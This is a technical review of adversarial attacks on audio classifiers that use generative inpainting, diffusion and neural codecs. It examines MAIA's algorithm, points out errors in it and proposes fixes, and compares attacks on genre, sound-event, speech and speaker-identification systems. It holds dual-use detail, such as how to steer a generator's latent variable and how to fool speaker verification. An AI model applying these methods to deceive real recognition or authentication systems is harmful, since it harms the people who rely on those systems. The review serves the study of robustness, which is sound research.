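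The local attacks have better signal-to-noise ratios largely because their noise lasts only three seconds. In the 10- and 25-second recordings that Su and colleagues used, cutting noise of constant loudness to three seconds raises the ratio by 5.2 dB and 9.2 dB respectively. On ATST-SED the ratio rose by only 4.2 dB, so the noise inside the window was, if anything, a little louder than in the global attack, and a listener would hear a similar hiss for a shorter time.

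The event that the attacker wanted to change determined these windows. Someone who wants to hide a dog bark at second 4 has to alter the audio around second 4, even if the detector is hard to fool there. A genre attacker can inpaint anywhere, because the clip has one label, and a good choice of window might recover some of the lost success. But a few altered seconds then have to outweigh the rest of the clip. MAIA's genre target, for example, averages its scores over three ten-second segments. If each segment scores 0.66 for blues and 0.24 for jazz, and all the inpainting falls in one segment, jazz wins the average only if its score there exceeds that of blues by more than 0.84, say 0.90 against 0.05. The attacker would have to turn a segment that the model scores as clearly blues into one that it scores as almost pure jazz, or spread the inpainting over several segments. Inpainting can at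 least change the audio more than Su and colleagues' noise, which they capped at 0.02 on CRNN and 0.05 on ATST-SED.

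## How a generative model fills a gap in a recording

After the attacker picks a stretch of the recording to replace, a generative model fills it. The length of the gap determines how many fillings are plausible. In a 20-millisecond gap in the middle of a held guitar note, the only sensible filling is more of the same note. *Diffusion-Based Audio Inpainting* (Moliner and Välimäki, 2023) explains that older restoration methods assume that the sound stays steady across the gap, and that they work for gaps of up to about 100 milliseconds.

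The assumption fails for a half-second gap because notes start and stop inside it. If the blues clip runs at 120 beats per minute, half a second is one beat, long enough for two quick notes. A guitarist who keeps to two octaves of the six-note blues scale has 13 options for each note: 12 pitches or a rest. That makes 169 ways to fill the beat, even without varying loudness, timing or bends. Many would sound odd, but dozens would probably sound natural.

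Let $x$ be the clip and $m$ the mask, a list with a 1 for every sample that may change and a 0 for every other sample. The generator receives only $x\odot(1-m)$, the clip with the gap blanked out, where $\odot$ means multiplying sample by sample. Two recordings that differ only inside the gap produce the same input, so no method can tell from that input which one was the original. In the blues clip, a half-second gap has 8,000 sample values to fill in.

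This is a problem for someone restoring an old recording, who wants the lost notes back, but it helps an attacker, who can search the plausible fillings for one that the classifier mislabels. Suppose that one plausible filling in fifty changes the label from blues to jazz. The probability that at least one of a hundred randomly chosen plausible fillings does so is then $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%.

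### Inside GACELA

*GACELA* (Marafioti, Majdak and colleagues, 2020) introduced the network of the same name, which MAIA uses to fill every gap. It is a generative adversarial network, meaning that its generator is trained to produce audio that other networks classify as real.

The generator first turns the audio on each side of the gap into a mel spectrogram. One encoder compresses the spectrogram of what comes before the gap, and a second encoder compresses what comes after. A decoder then combines the two results with a latent variable $z$, a list of 128 random numbers, and outputs a spectrogram for the missing stretch:

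$$S_{\text{gap}}=\mathrm{Dec}\big(E_{\text{before}}(x_{\text{before}}),\;E_{\text{after}}(x_{\text{after}}),\;z\big).$$

The model's output is a magnitude spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency in each window but not its phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle. Both are needed to reconstruct the sound, so a last step estimates phases that agree from one overlapping window to the next and combines them with the magnitudes to produce a waveform.

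GACELA discards the frames inside the gap before its encoders run, so changing the audio there does not change the filling if $z$ stays the same. This is a problem for MAIA's white-box attack, which passes altered gap audio back to the generator.

Training also involves five discriminators, networks that learn to tell real music from generated music. They work on different time scales, so a filling must have the right texture from moment to moment and also suit the longer passage around it. The discriminators aren't used after training, so nothing in GACELA checks during an attack that the filling still sounds like music, and an attacker can expect good results only from the kind of $z$ used in training. If those values came from a standard normal distribution, nearly every $z$ had a length close to $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3. An attacker whose search reaches a length of 30 gets outputs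 of a kind that no discriminator scored during training.

### What the latent variable and the context control

A generator of this type can learn to ignore $z$ and return only one filling for each context, which would leave an attacker no alternative fillings to search. GACELA avoids this. Marafioti and colleagues found that changing $z$ while keeping the context fixed changed the notes and chords in the gap. Their project page, *The adversarial context encoder*, has sound samples of several fillings for one context.

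An attacker can therefore try different fillings by changing $z$, which means adjusting 128 numbers instead of 8,000 samples. Nearly all combinations of 8,000 samples are noise, but the decoder produces some kind of music each time. It can't produce every plausible filling, though. If none of the fillings it can produce changes the label, more searching won't help, and the attacker needs a different gap or a different generator.

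Marafioti and colleagues found that the encoder relied mostly on the 1.4 seconds or so nearest the gap, out of 5.6 seconds of context. At 120 beats per minute, that is under three beats, while one round of a twelve-bar blues lasts 24 seconds. The network can match the chords on either side of the gap, but if the missing riff also occurred ten seconds earlier, that copy has almost no effect on the filling, even though a listener might well remember it.

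### Gap lengths and types of music

Marafioti and colleagues trained a separate network for each type of music and each gap length (372, 743 and 1,486 milliseconds). Listeners in their test often noticed the fillings without finding them disturbing, but each network was tested only on the type of music and gap length it was trained for.

MAIA's half-second chunks fall between the two shorter gap lengths, 372 and 743 milliseconds. With the 743-millisecond network, the attacker also replaces 243 milliseconds of music outside the chunk, while the 372-millisecond network leaves 128 milliseconds of the chunk unchanged. The tenth-of-a-second sub-chunks fit worse still, since even the shortest network replaces almost four times as much audio. The attacker could generate 372 milliseconds and keep only the middle 100, but GACELA generates audio to join the recording at the two ends of the full gap,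 so a piece cut from the middle might start halfway through a note.

MAIA's genre test has a similar problem. The ten genres in GTZAN are blues, classical, country, disco, hip hop, jazz, metal, pop, reggae and rock (*Machine learning for music genre*, 2019). A separate network for each genre and gap length would mean thirty networks. Marafioti and colleagues published six files of trained weights, one for rock. An attacker could train the missing networks, but GTZAN has only about 50 minutes of audio per genre, and some of its clips are repeats (Sturm, *The GTZAN dataset*, 2013). Training on the same clips that the attack will alter would also make the fillings look better than they should.

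Liu and colleagues don't mention retraining or state the gap length they used. These details could affect the classifier's answer as well as the sound quality. If a network trained on rock fills half a second of a reggae clip, the result may well sound like rock, and that alone could change the answer, without any guidance from the target model. An experiment with random values of $z$ would show how often this happens, but the paper doesn't include one.

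### Filling a gap by removing noise

Diffusion models remove the restriction on gap length. During training, the model receives recordings with random noise of many different strengths added, and learns to estimate the clean recording. To generate music, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time. Moliner and Välimäki train theirs on complete recordings and bring in the gap only when the model runs. With $y=x\odot(1-m)$ for the known audio, each of their 70 steps goes roughly as follows:

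1. The network takes the current noisy version $x_i$ and estimates the clean clip, $\hat{x}$.
2. The method measures how far the estimate is from the known audio, $\|y-(1-m)\odot\hat{x}\|^2$, and uses the gradient to reduce that error.
3. It pastes the known samples over the estimate, giving $\hat{x}'=y+m\odot\hat{x}$, so that only the gap keeps generated audio.
4. It moves from noise level $\sigma_i$ to the next lower one:

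$$x_{i-1}=\hat{x}'+\frac{\sigma_{i-1}}{\sigma_i}\,\big(x_i-\hat{x}'\big).$$

For example, if the noise level drops from 0.5 to 0.4, a sample with a current value of 0.9 and an estimated clean value of 0.4 moves to 0.8. Early steps determine the broad outline of the filled-in audio, and later steps determine the detail.

Step 2 is useful even with step 3 because its gradient passes through the whole network and so changes the estimate inside the gap as well, while pasting only fixes the audio outside it. In *Solving Audio Inverse Problems with a Diffusion Model* (Moliner, Lehtinen and Välimäki, 2022), listeners rated fillings made by pasting alone much lower.

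Only the mask specifies the gap, so one network can fill gaps of 100 or 500 milliseconds. This would suit MAIA's changing chunk sizes much better than GACELA does. Quality still falls as gaps get longer. Moliner and Välimäki tested gaps of 25 to 300 milliseconds because, in their earlier work with gaps of up to 1.5 seconds, the model had generated notes that were statistically plausible but wrong for the piece. Wrong notes may matter less to an attacker than to a restorer if the listener doesn't know the piece.

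The starting noise plays the same role as GACELA's $z$, since different noise gives a different filling. But it is as long as the audio, 65,536 numbers for the 2.97-second segments in the 2022 paper, and the sampler adds fresh noise along the way. This makes searching by trial and error much harder than with the 128 numbers in $z$. It is also slower, since each segment took 84 seconds on a graphics card, including step 2. At that speed, making a new filling for each of the 1,000 queries that MAIA's black-box attack allows would take more than 23 hours per clip.

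Moliner and colleagues also compared their diffusion model with GACELA on four piano excerpts, with three gap lengths each. Listeners rated how plausible the fillings sounded. The diffusion model scored marginally higher, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Its main advantage over GACELA was therefore that one network could fill any gap, and do other repair jobs, without retraining.

### Filling a gap with tokens

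Another kind of diffusion works on codes instead of samples. *Token-Based Audio Inpainting via Discrete Diffusion* (Dror, Shoham and colleagues, 2025) uses an audio tokeniser, a network that converts sound into a sequence of codes from a fixed vocabulary, here 4,096 of them. About 300 codes cover four seconds, so half a second takes about 37. During training, the method hides runs of codes, and a transformer learns to recover them from the rest. To fill a gap, the method starts with all the gap's codes hidden and chooses them over many steps, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. A decoder turns the codes back into sound, and only the part inside the gap goes into the recording, with a 10-millisecond crossfade at each end. *VampNet* (Flores García, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2023) had already used masked codes to inpaint music, in 36 passes.

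The choice of each code is partly random, so repeated runs give different fillings. An attacker can't select a filling by setting a short list of numbers, and would have to influence the choice of each code or generate many fillings and pick one.

Dror and colleagues compared their method with GACELA on piano recordings. The automatic score in the table runs from 0, for a difference nobody can hear, down to −4, for a very annoying one. Listeners rated overall quality from 1 to 5.

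| Audio | Automatic score, 375 ms gap | Automatic score, 750 ms gap | Listeners' mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GACELA | −3.23 | −3.32 | 3.51 |
| Diffusion model of Moliner and Välimäki | not tested | not tested | 3.51 |
| Token method of Dror and colleagues | −2.30 | −2.60 | 3.64 |
| Original recording | – | – | 4.12 |

The token method clearly beats GACELA on the automatic scores, but these measure how closely a filling resembles the lost original. A different melody that fits just as well scores poorly, although it would work just as well for an attacker. The listeners rated the fillings without comparing them with the originals, and their ratings for the three methods were close. The lead of 0.13 is small beside a standard deviation of about 1.3, and each method's average comes from only ten clips. The token method also shares one of GACELA's limitations, because Dror and colleagues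 trained separate models for their two collections, one of piano and one of classical music.

### Starting from audio that already exists

The generators described so far do not use the audio that was originally in the gap. GACELA takes no input for it, Moliner and Välimäki's method starts from noise, and Dror and colleagues give the tokeniser silence in place of the missing audio and then hide the resulting codes. This suits restoration, where the original is lost, but an attacker still has the original and may want a filling that stays close to it.

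A method by Turland, Moliner and Välimäki offers a way to do this, although they designed it for another purpose. They wanted to stop diffusion models from wandering off the tune in long gaps. The method searches the rest of the song for a passage whose surroundings resemble the surroundings of the gap, and uses that passage as a guide, $g$. Step 2 of the diffusion procedure then reduces two errors at once:

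$$w_y\,\big\|(1-m)\odot(y-\hat{x})\big\|^2+w_g\,\big\|m\odot(g-\hat{x})\big\|^2 .$$

The first term comes from ordinary diffusion inpainting and keeps the estimate close to the known audio. The second term pulls the generated audio towards the guide, with a strength set by the weight $w_g$. When $w_g=0$, the method reduces to ordinary diffusion inpainting.

Turland, Moliner and Välimäki (2025), in *Similarity-Guided Diffusion for Long-Gap Music Inpainting*, tested guided diffusion on piano pieces with two-second gaps. The stronger of two guide settings got the highest average rating, above both unguided diffusion and copying the guide into the gap. When the song contained a very close match, copying did just as well.

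A year later, *Music Inpainting with Similarity-Guided Latent Diffusion* (Turland, Moliner and Välimäki, 2026) applied the idea to ACE-Step 1.5, an open model trained on a large and varied collection of music, to fill five-second gaps. This loosens GACELA's other restriction, since one network now covers rock, reggae, metal and folk. A version with up to 15 guides at once came first on all six automatic measures, though sometimes by a tiny margin (on one measure, 0.843 against 0.842 for plain copying). Listeners generally preferred the guided fillings to the unguided ones, though this varied by excerpt. Neither paper includes GACELA in its comparisons.

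The formula does not require the guide to come from elsewhere in the song, so an attacker could use the original contents of the gap, or a version already altered to mislead the classifier, and the model would generate something musical near it. The token approach allows a cruder version of this. Leaving some of a passage's codes unmasked produces a variation on the passage, which Flores García and colleagues describe as one use of VampNet. Both methods limit the attacker's freedom, because a filling held close to the original blues lick will probably still be classified as blues. If the filling is held only loosely, it may be no closer to the original than one from GACELA.

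## White-box attacks: steering the generator with gradients

A white-box attacker can use the classifier's gradients to steer the generator instead of producing fillings at random. Steering matters most when the attacker wants a specific wrong label. Torp and colleagues' attacks reached the chosen label on 70.0% to 91.8% of clips when the models under attack guided the audio generator, and on at most 7.8% without that guidance.

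### MAIA's loop

MAIA starts with an ordinary inpainting. With $x$ for the clip and $m$ for the mask, as before, and $G$ for the generator, the starting point is

$$x_{\text{inp}}=x\odot(1-m)+G\big(x\odot(1-m)\big)\odot m ,$$

which keeps the original recording outside the gap and puts GACELA's filling inside it. Liu and colleagues then repeat three operations, up to ten times.

**Loss.** The attacker computes

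$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{\text{rec}}\,d(x_{\text{inp}},x)+\lambda_{\text{att}}\,\ell\big(M(x_{\text{inp}}),y\big).$$

The term $d$ measures how far the filling is from the original audio. The term $\ell$ is the cross-entropy of the target model $M$ on the true label $y$, which is the negative logarithm of that label's score. For the blues clip with a score of 0.66, $\ell$ is 0.42. The weights $\lambda_{\text{rec}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{att}}$ balance the two terms.

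**Gradient step.** Every sample in the gap moves by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$x_{\text{inp}}\leftarrow x_{\text{inp}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_{\text{inp}}}\mathcal{L}\odot m\big).$$

**Re-inpainting.** The generator receives the altered gap along with the context and produces the gap again:

$$x_{\text{inp}}\leftarrow x\odot(1-m)+G\big(x_{\text{inp}}\odot m,\;x\odot(1-m)\big)\odot m .$$

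The last operation is meant to make the altered audio sound like music again, since a signed step on a waveform mostly adds noise.

The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so only the ratio of the two weights matters. Liu and colleagues searched over the values 0.5, 1 and 2 for each weight, and these nine combinations give only five distinct settings. The sign function also discards the size of the mask values. If the attacker uses a Grad-CAM map rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a sample with a mask value of 0.01 moves as far as one with a value of 1.

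### One step on a toy clip

Suppose the gap has only two samples, $a$ and $b$, and the classifier has only two labels. Let the blues logit minus the jazz logit be

$$D=0.8+2a-b .$$

In the original recording, $a=0.4$ and $b=0.5$, so blues leads by 1.1. The generator's first filling is $a=0.3$, $b=0.4$, which gives a lead of 1.0 and a blues score of 0.73. Let $d$ be the sum of the squared differences from the original, set both weights to 1, and let $\alpha=0.1$.

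Raising $a$ makes the clip more blues-like, which lowers the cross-entropy with a slope of −0.54. Raising $b$ does the opposite, with a slope of 0.27. The distance term has a slope of −0.2 for both samples because both are 0.1 below the original. The total slopes are −0.74 for $a$ and 0.07 for $b$. The update moves each sample opposite to the sign of its total slope, so $a$ rises to 0.4 and $b$ falls to 0.3. The lead of blues grows from 1.0 to 1.3.

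| Version of the step | Gap samples | Lead of blues | Blues score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.3, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| As printed | 0.4, 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| Attack term reversed, both weights 1 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Attack term reversed, weights 2 (distance) and 0.5 (attack) | 0.4, 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.75 |

### The sign of the attack term

The update as printed minimises cross-entropy on the true label, which makes the classifier more confident in the correct answer. Liu and colleagues clearly intend the opposite, since they write that the loss should "reduce the confidence of the correct label", and their black-box attack keeps the candidates that maximise the same loss.

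The repair is to subtract the attack term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{\text{rec}}\,d(x_{\text{inp}},x)-\lambda_{\text{att}}\,\ell\big(M(x_{\text{inp}}),y\big).$$

Changing the minus sign in the update to a plus would also raise the cross-entropy, but it would reverse the distance term too, pushing the filling away from the original.

With the corrected loss and no re-inpainting, blues's lead over jazz in the toy example falls by 0.3 each round, and jazz overtakes blues in the fourth. The result still depends on the weights. In the last row of the table, the distance term dominates for $a$, and the step restores the original two samples exactly.

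This is probably an error in the write-up rather than the experiment. Liu and colleagues report that the white-box attack fooled both target models more than 90% of the time, which would be very odd if it pushed towards the correct label. They say only that $\ell$ "can be" a cross-entropy loss, so their code may have used the opposite sign.

### The altered gap never reaches the generator

The problem with re-inpainting is harder to explain as a misprint. The formula passes both the altered gap and the context to the generator, but the network in *GACELA* has no input for the gap's contents.

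So the gradient step has no effect on the next filling. If $z$ stays the same, GACELA returns the filling it produced at the start. In the toy clip, the samples go back to 0.3 and 0.4 in each of the ten rounds.

If the network draws a new $z$ each time, the loop becomes a random search over eleven fillings. If one plausible filling in fifty changes the label, as assumed earlier, the probability that at least one of the eleven does so is about 20%. To achieve this rate, the attacker must stop at the first success, because the printed algorithm returns the last filling it made, which would succeed only 2% of the time.

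Liu and colleagues must have run something else. They may have retrained GACELA with an extra input for the gap. They may have skipped the final re-inpainting, in which case the attack is projected gradient descent inside a mask, starting from generated music and without an explicit cap. Or they may have designed the loop for another generator. They promise details of "two state-of-the-art inpainting models" but describe only GACELA, so a second model may have been cut from an earlier draft.

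These would be quite different attacks. If the last operation is a gradient step, the listener hears generated music with computed noise on top, and if it is a re-inpainting, the listener hears only what the generator can produce. Several missing details would help to tell them apart:

- The step size $\alpha$ isn't in the paper. Over ten rounds a sample can move by up to $10\alpha$, so this number largely determines how audible any leftover noise would be.
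- Liu and colleagues take the distance $d$ from the inpainting model's own loss functions. But GACELA learned from discriminators, and Marafioti and colleagues deliberately avoided a regression loss because it would push the network towards an average of all the plausible fillings.
- The loop may stop early when the attack success rate passes a threshold, but a success rate describes a set of clips and the loop handles one clip.
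- The paper doesn't give the loss that replaces cross-entropy for CoverHunter's embeddings.

### Taking the gradient through the latent variable

The most direct repair is to stop altering the audio and alter $z$ instead. The filled clip is then a function of $z$,

$$x_{\text{inp}}(z)=x\odot(1-m)+G\big(z,\;x\odot(1-m)\big)\odot m ,$$

and the attacker moves $z$ in the direction that raises the cross-entropy:

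$$z\leftarrow\Pi\Big(z+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_z\,\ell\big(M(x_{\text{inp}}(z)),y\big)\Big).$$

MAIA's black-box version already calls the generator in this form, with only $z$ and the context as inputs. Training software can carry the slopes from the gap's thousands of samples back through the decoder to the 128 numbers in $z$. For the toy clip, suppose raising one latent number by 1 raises $a$ by 0.5 and lowers $b$ by 1, which increases the lead of blues by 2. Lowering that number by 0.6 then takes the lead from 1.0 to −0.2. The decoder's new samples are 0.0 and 1.0, so the change is large but still comes from the decoder.

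GACELA constructs the phases outside the network, so the gradient cannot pass from the classifier back to the decoder unless the attacker finds a substitute for that step. A simple substitute is to treat the phases as fixed while computing the gradient and reconstruct them after the update.

The projection $\Pi$ keeps $z$ in the range used in training. Marafioti and colleagues drew $z$ from a uniform distribution, so the attacker can clip each number to its permitted range. Clipping is a weak safeguard because signed steps push many of the 128 numbers to the ends of the range at once, which almost never happens in a random draw. If the range is −1 to 1, a typical $z$ has a length of about 6.5, while a $z$ with every number at −1 or 1 has a length of 11.3. The decoder was trained on practically no such combinations, even though each number is within its permitted range.

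Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, raise this as a general objection to attacks on the latent variables of generative adversarial networks. On ImageNet, an attack through the latents of the image generator BigGAN fooled the classifier on 96.8% of images, but precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, fell from 0.95 to 0.81. Some images also changed into the attacker's target class. These shouldn't count as successes, because the classifier labels them correctly.

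Their own diffusion attack lowered precision only from 0.94 to 0.90. It did less well on another quality measure in the same comparison, the Fréchet inception distance between generated and real images, which rose by about 31% for BigGAN and 32% for the diffusion model. The objection is sound in principle, but the image results don't show that latent attacks always do much more damage. In music, the comparable failure would be filling a gap in a blues recording with actual jazz.

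### Regenerating inside the gradient

A generator that accepts existing audio would let an attacker keep MAIA's original plan. Two years earlier, Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023) introduced a working form of this approach for images in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*. Their method, Diff-PGD, regenerates an image $x$ by adding a moderate amount of noise and then removing it with a diffusion model. The result, written $R(x)$, keeps the general content of $x$ and replaces details that look unnatural. Less noise preserves more of the input.

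Diff-PGD measures the classifier's loss after the regeneration, and follows its gradient back to the input:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{k}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x^{k}}\,\ell\big(f(R(x^{k})),y\big)\Big).$$

Here $f$ is the target classifier, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ enforces the usual cap. MAIA computes its gradient before regenerating, so the gradient doesn't account for the possibility that a change fools the classifier only through details the generator will smooth away. The gradient in Diff-PGD includes the effect of this smoothing.

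Xue and colleagues made adversarial images with ordinary projected gradient descent, then passed them through a diffusion model before classification. The attack still succeeded on 35% of images, compared with 88% when they optimised through the regeneration. MAIA alternates between steps and regenerations, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a generator that did read the altered gap could still undo much of each step.

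Computing the gradient takes extra memory and time because it must pass through every denoising step as well as the classifier. Xue and colleagues avoid this by treating the regeneration as if its output changed in proportion to its input. They compute the gradient at the regenerated image and apply it directly to the input. This saved about half the time and three quarters of the graphics memory, and the success rate on whole images stayed high.

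The shortcut closely resembles MAIA's loop, since both take the gradient at regenerated content and then regenerate again. However, Diff-PGD accumulates its steps in a working copy and regenerates from that copy every time, while MAIA discards the copy and continues from the regenerated clip, losing whatever the generator removes. Keeping the working copy would be a small change to MAIA's published algorithm, but it would still need a generator that uses the gap's contents.

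A masked version, Diff-rPGD, confines the change to one region. At each denoising step, it replaces everything outside the mask with the original image, noised to the level of that step, so the diffusion model makes the new region fit its surroundings. The diffusion inpainting methods for audio treat the known samples around a gap in much the same way.

### Guidance during denoising

Diff-PGD runs a full regeneration for every gradient step. Dai and colleagues instead add the classifier's gradient to each denoising step of a single generation. They derive the formula for adding it from how a diffusion model samples.

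At each step, the model draws the next, slightly cleaner version from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The attacker wants a draw that the classifier $f$ gives the wrong label $y_a$. By Bayes' theorem, the distribution of such draws is proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\;p_f(y_a\,|\,x).$$

If the logarithm of $p_f$ is roughly a straight line near $\mu$, with slope $g$, the product is again a normal distribution with the same variance, and its mean is $\mu+\sigma^2 g$. The attacker can therefore sample as usual and add a shift:

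$$x^{*}=x+s\,\sigma^2\,\nabla_x\log p_f(y_a\,|\,x).$$

$s$ sets the strength of the guidance, and the factor $\sigma^2$ shrinks the shift as the noise falls. With $s=1$, a slope of 3 moves a value by 0.12 when $\sigma=0.2$ and by 0.0075 when $\sigma=0.05$. The attack therefore has little effect on the late steps, which determine fine detail, and the denoising steps that remain after the early shifts can remove anything unnatural those shifts introduced. A signed step would move every value by the same amount, however large its slope.

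Dai and colleagues add a second kind of guidance, which adjusts the noise that generation starts from. After a complete run, they compute the classifier's gradient on the finished image, add a multiple of it to the starting noise, and generate again. They allowed five such runs for ImageNet. The attack fooled ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on 99.8% of images and took about nine seconds per image. Very strong guidance produced unrealistic images.

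Guidance works poorly in the early steps, when the picture is mostly noise and a classifier trained on clean pictures can't classify it. Dai and colleagues confirm that their guidance has little effect in those steps. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025), which attacks image-recognition systems, avoids the problem by comparing the target picture with the model's current estimate of the clean image.

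Diffusion inpainting already estimates the clean audio at every step to compare it with the known samples. An attacker could run the genre classifier on the same estimate and add its loss to the known-audio error. The classifier's gradient could then steer the generator many times while it fills a single gap, but the attack would be slow because diffusion sampling is slow.

### Masks that protect the important region

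The image attacks also use class activation maps, but they point them the other way. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *AdvDiffuser*, compute a Grad-CAM map $m$ for the true label and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. At every denoising step they take a small adversarial step on the whole image, with an $L_2$ cap that shrinks as the noise does, and then blend:

$$x_{t-1}=m\odot x^{\text{orig}}_{t-1}+(1-m)\odot\hat{x}_{t-1}.$$

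Here $x^{\text{orig}}_{t-1}$ is the original image with the appropriate amount of noise, and $\hat{x}_{t-1}$ is the attacked version. Bright areas of the map preserve the original, while the attack can change the background. Chen and colleagues call this adversarial inpainting, although their mask protects the regions that MAIA's mask replaces.

Huang and Tang make the same choice with a different map, ScoreCAM. It masks the input with each feature map in turn, runs the classifier on the result, and weights the feature map by the resulting score. Unlike Grad-CAM, it doesn't need gradients, but it requires many more passes through the classifier.

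In a photograph, the bright region usually contains the labeled object. If the attacker repaints the bird, people may no longer see a bird, and the example fails even if it fools the classifier. Repainting the branches behind the bird is less risky. The same applies to a sound-event detector, where the critical half-second may be the dog bark itself.

MAIA can replace the segment that the classifier relies on most. This choice of mask is easier to defend for genre than for many other labels, because listeners can still recognise a blues recording from the rest of the clip. The justification doesn't automatically carry over to alarms or spoken words.

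None of these attacks clearly leads in success rate. Dai and colleagues report 99.8% for AdvDiff and 95.4% for AdvDiffuser against ResNet-50. Huang and Tang report 92.1% and 91.4% for the same two methods against the same type of network, and 97.6% for their own. Plain projected gradient descent reached 94.4% in Huang and Tang's comparison, more than either of the older diffusion attacks. Changing the label is rarely difficult with full access to the weights, so the case for using diffusion depends on how natural the result looks.

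### DiffAttack: a constraint in voice conversion

*DiffAttack* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses the classifier's gradient to train the generator, instead of applying it during generation. The attack targets speaker identification, the task of naming the person speaking, and is unrelated to an image attack of the same name. It starts from DiffVC, a voice-conversion model that takes a sentence spoken by one person and produces it in the voice of another.

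DiffVC's encoder turns the recording's mel spectrogram into that of an average voice, in which each speech sound has its typical shape across many speakers. This keeps the words and removes most of the speaker's vocal characteristics. A decoder then runs a diffusion process in reverse, guided by a numerical description of the target speaker, to produce a spectrogram in that speaker's voice. A separate network turns the spectrogram into a waveform.

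DiffAttack changes the decoder's training. At a given noise level $t$, a speaker classifier examines the current spectrogram $x_t$. If it already names the target speaker, training continues as normal. If it doesn't, the method looks for a small change $\delta$, under a cap, that makes the classifier more likely to name that speaker. It then adds a loss for the distance between the altered spectrogram and the real one:

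$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\big\|x_{\text{tgt}}-(x_t+\delta)\big\|_2 .$$

After training, the decoder produces converted speech without using the classifier again. How the extra loss affects the decoder isn't entirely clear, because the overall training formula that Wang and colleagues give is the ordinary diffusion objective, with no adversarial term.

The evaluation used 500 recordings converted into the voices of ten target speakers, five women and five men. A conversion counted as successful if the identification system named the target speaker. Listeners rated quality and similarity to the target on five-point scales.

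| Method | Attack success rate | Quality | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DiffVC | 28.40% | 3.92 | 3.88 |
| Earlier voice conversion with an adversarial constraint | 57.30% | 3.65 | 3.76 |
| DiffVC with a speaker classifier in training | 57.60% | 3.72 | 3.74 |
| DiffAttack | 65.76% | 3.88 | 3.85 |
| Plain DiffVC with adversarial noise added afterwards | 73.40% | 3.40 | 3.71 |

The noise attack succeeds 7.64 percentage points more often than DiffAttack, but listeners could hear the difference, and its quality rating is about half a point lower. DiffAttack sounds almost the same as plain conversion; the 0.04 difference in quality is within the margins of error. Wang and colleagues call the noise attack's success rate an upper limit, though it is only the rate that one noise attack achieved under its own cap.

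Most of DiffAttack's improvement over plain conversion comes from adding an ordinary speaker classifier to training, which raises the success rate from 28.40% to 57.60%. The adversarial constraint adds another 8.16 points. The target system and the classifier used in training were both ECAPA-TDNN models, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the speech would fool a different kind of system.

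These recordings are meant to make both human listeners and the machine misidentify the speaker as the target, so they aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense either. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Attack to Automatic Speech Recognition* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same voice-conversion model for the more familiar purpose of causing speech-recognition errors. The attack alters the model's latent representation of each recording, and the paper reports an average success rate 11 percentage points above that of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

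### Latent offsets in a neural codec

In June 2026, Bhattacharya and colleagues published an attack that also uses gradients only during training, and afterwards needs only a few milliseconds per clip. It works inside the Descript Audio Codec, a neural codec with one network that compresses audio and another that reconstructs it. They froze both networks and placed a small trainable generator between them.

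The codec's encoder $E$ turns the waveform into a grid of numbers, $z=E(x)$. Unlike GACELA's latent variable, this $z$ describes the recording itself. The generator $G_\theta$ receives the grid plus a description of the desired label, $e_t$, and produces an offset:

$$\delta_z=\mathrm{clip}\big(G_\theta(z+e_t)+\alpha z,\;-2,\;2\big),\qquad z_{\text{adv}}=\mathrm{clip}\big(z+\delta_z,\;-5,\;5\big).$$

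Here $\alpha$ is a learned scaling factor, and the frozen decoder turns $z_{\text{adv}}$ into sound. A codec normally rounds its latent numbers to entries in a fixed codebook, which would block the gradient, so the attack works on the numbers before rounding.

During training, the reconstructed sound passes through a differentiable mel spectrogram transform into the target classifier. The loss combines a cross-entropy term for the chosen label, a margin term like the one in the Carlini–Wagner attack, and a penalty on the size of $\delta_z$. For speaker verification, similarity to a target speaker's embedding replaces the label's score. The gradient flows from the classifier back through the decoder to the generator's weights. After training, attacking a new clip takes one pass through the encoder, generator and decoder, without computing gradients.

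| Task | Untargeted success | Targeted success | FAPG, targeted | CGAN, targeted | Time per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (Speech Commands) | 96.58% | 77.65% | 80.77% | 93.56% | 6.7 ms |
| Urban sounds (UrbanSound8K) | 99.11% | 97.17% | 96.52% | 77.13% | 3.9 ms |
| City scenes | 100% | 94.07% | 95.80% | 95.97% | 5.6 ms |
| Speaker verification | 100% | 99.80% | 78.40% | training failed | 3.5 ms |

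The older attacks FAPG and CGAN also use a trained generator, but theirs directly produces a perturbation of the waveform. The codec attack has the highest untargeted success rate on every task. These rates equal 100% minus the accuracy after the attack, so clips that the classifier already got wrong count as successes. Excluding those clips would make almost no difference at rates this high. On urban sounds, where the classifier was right on 86.22% of clips before the attack, the rate would fall only from 99.11% to about 99.0%.

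The targeted results are mixed. Both older generators beat the codec attack on spoken commands, CGAN by 16 points, and both are slightly ahead on city scenes. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that the short speech sounds in a one-second command are hard to change through the codec's latents. CGAN doesn't use the codec, so its result fits that explanation, which would mean the codec was a handicap on this task.

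They also attribute the attack's strength to the compactness of the latent space. The codec reduces 16,000 samples to about 50 positions in time, but each position holds many numbers. If each holds 1,024, the width of the generator's first layer, a one-second command becomes about 51,200 numbers, more than three times as many as the waveform has. In that case, any advantage would have to come from how the codec organises sound, not from having fewer numbers to change.

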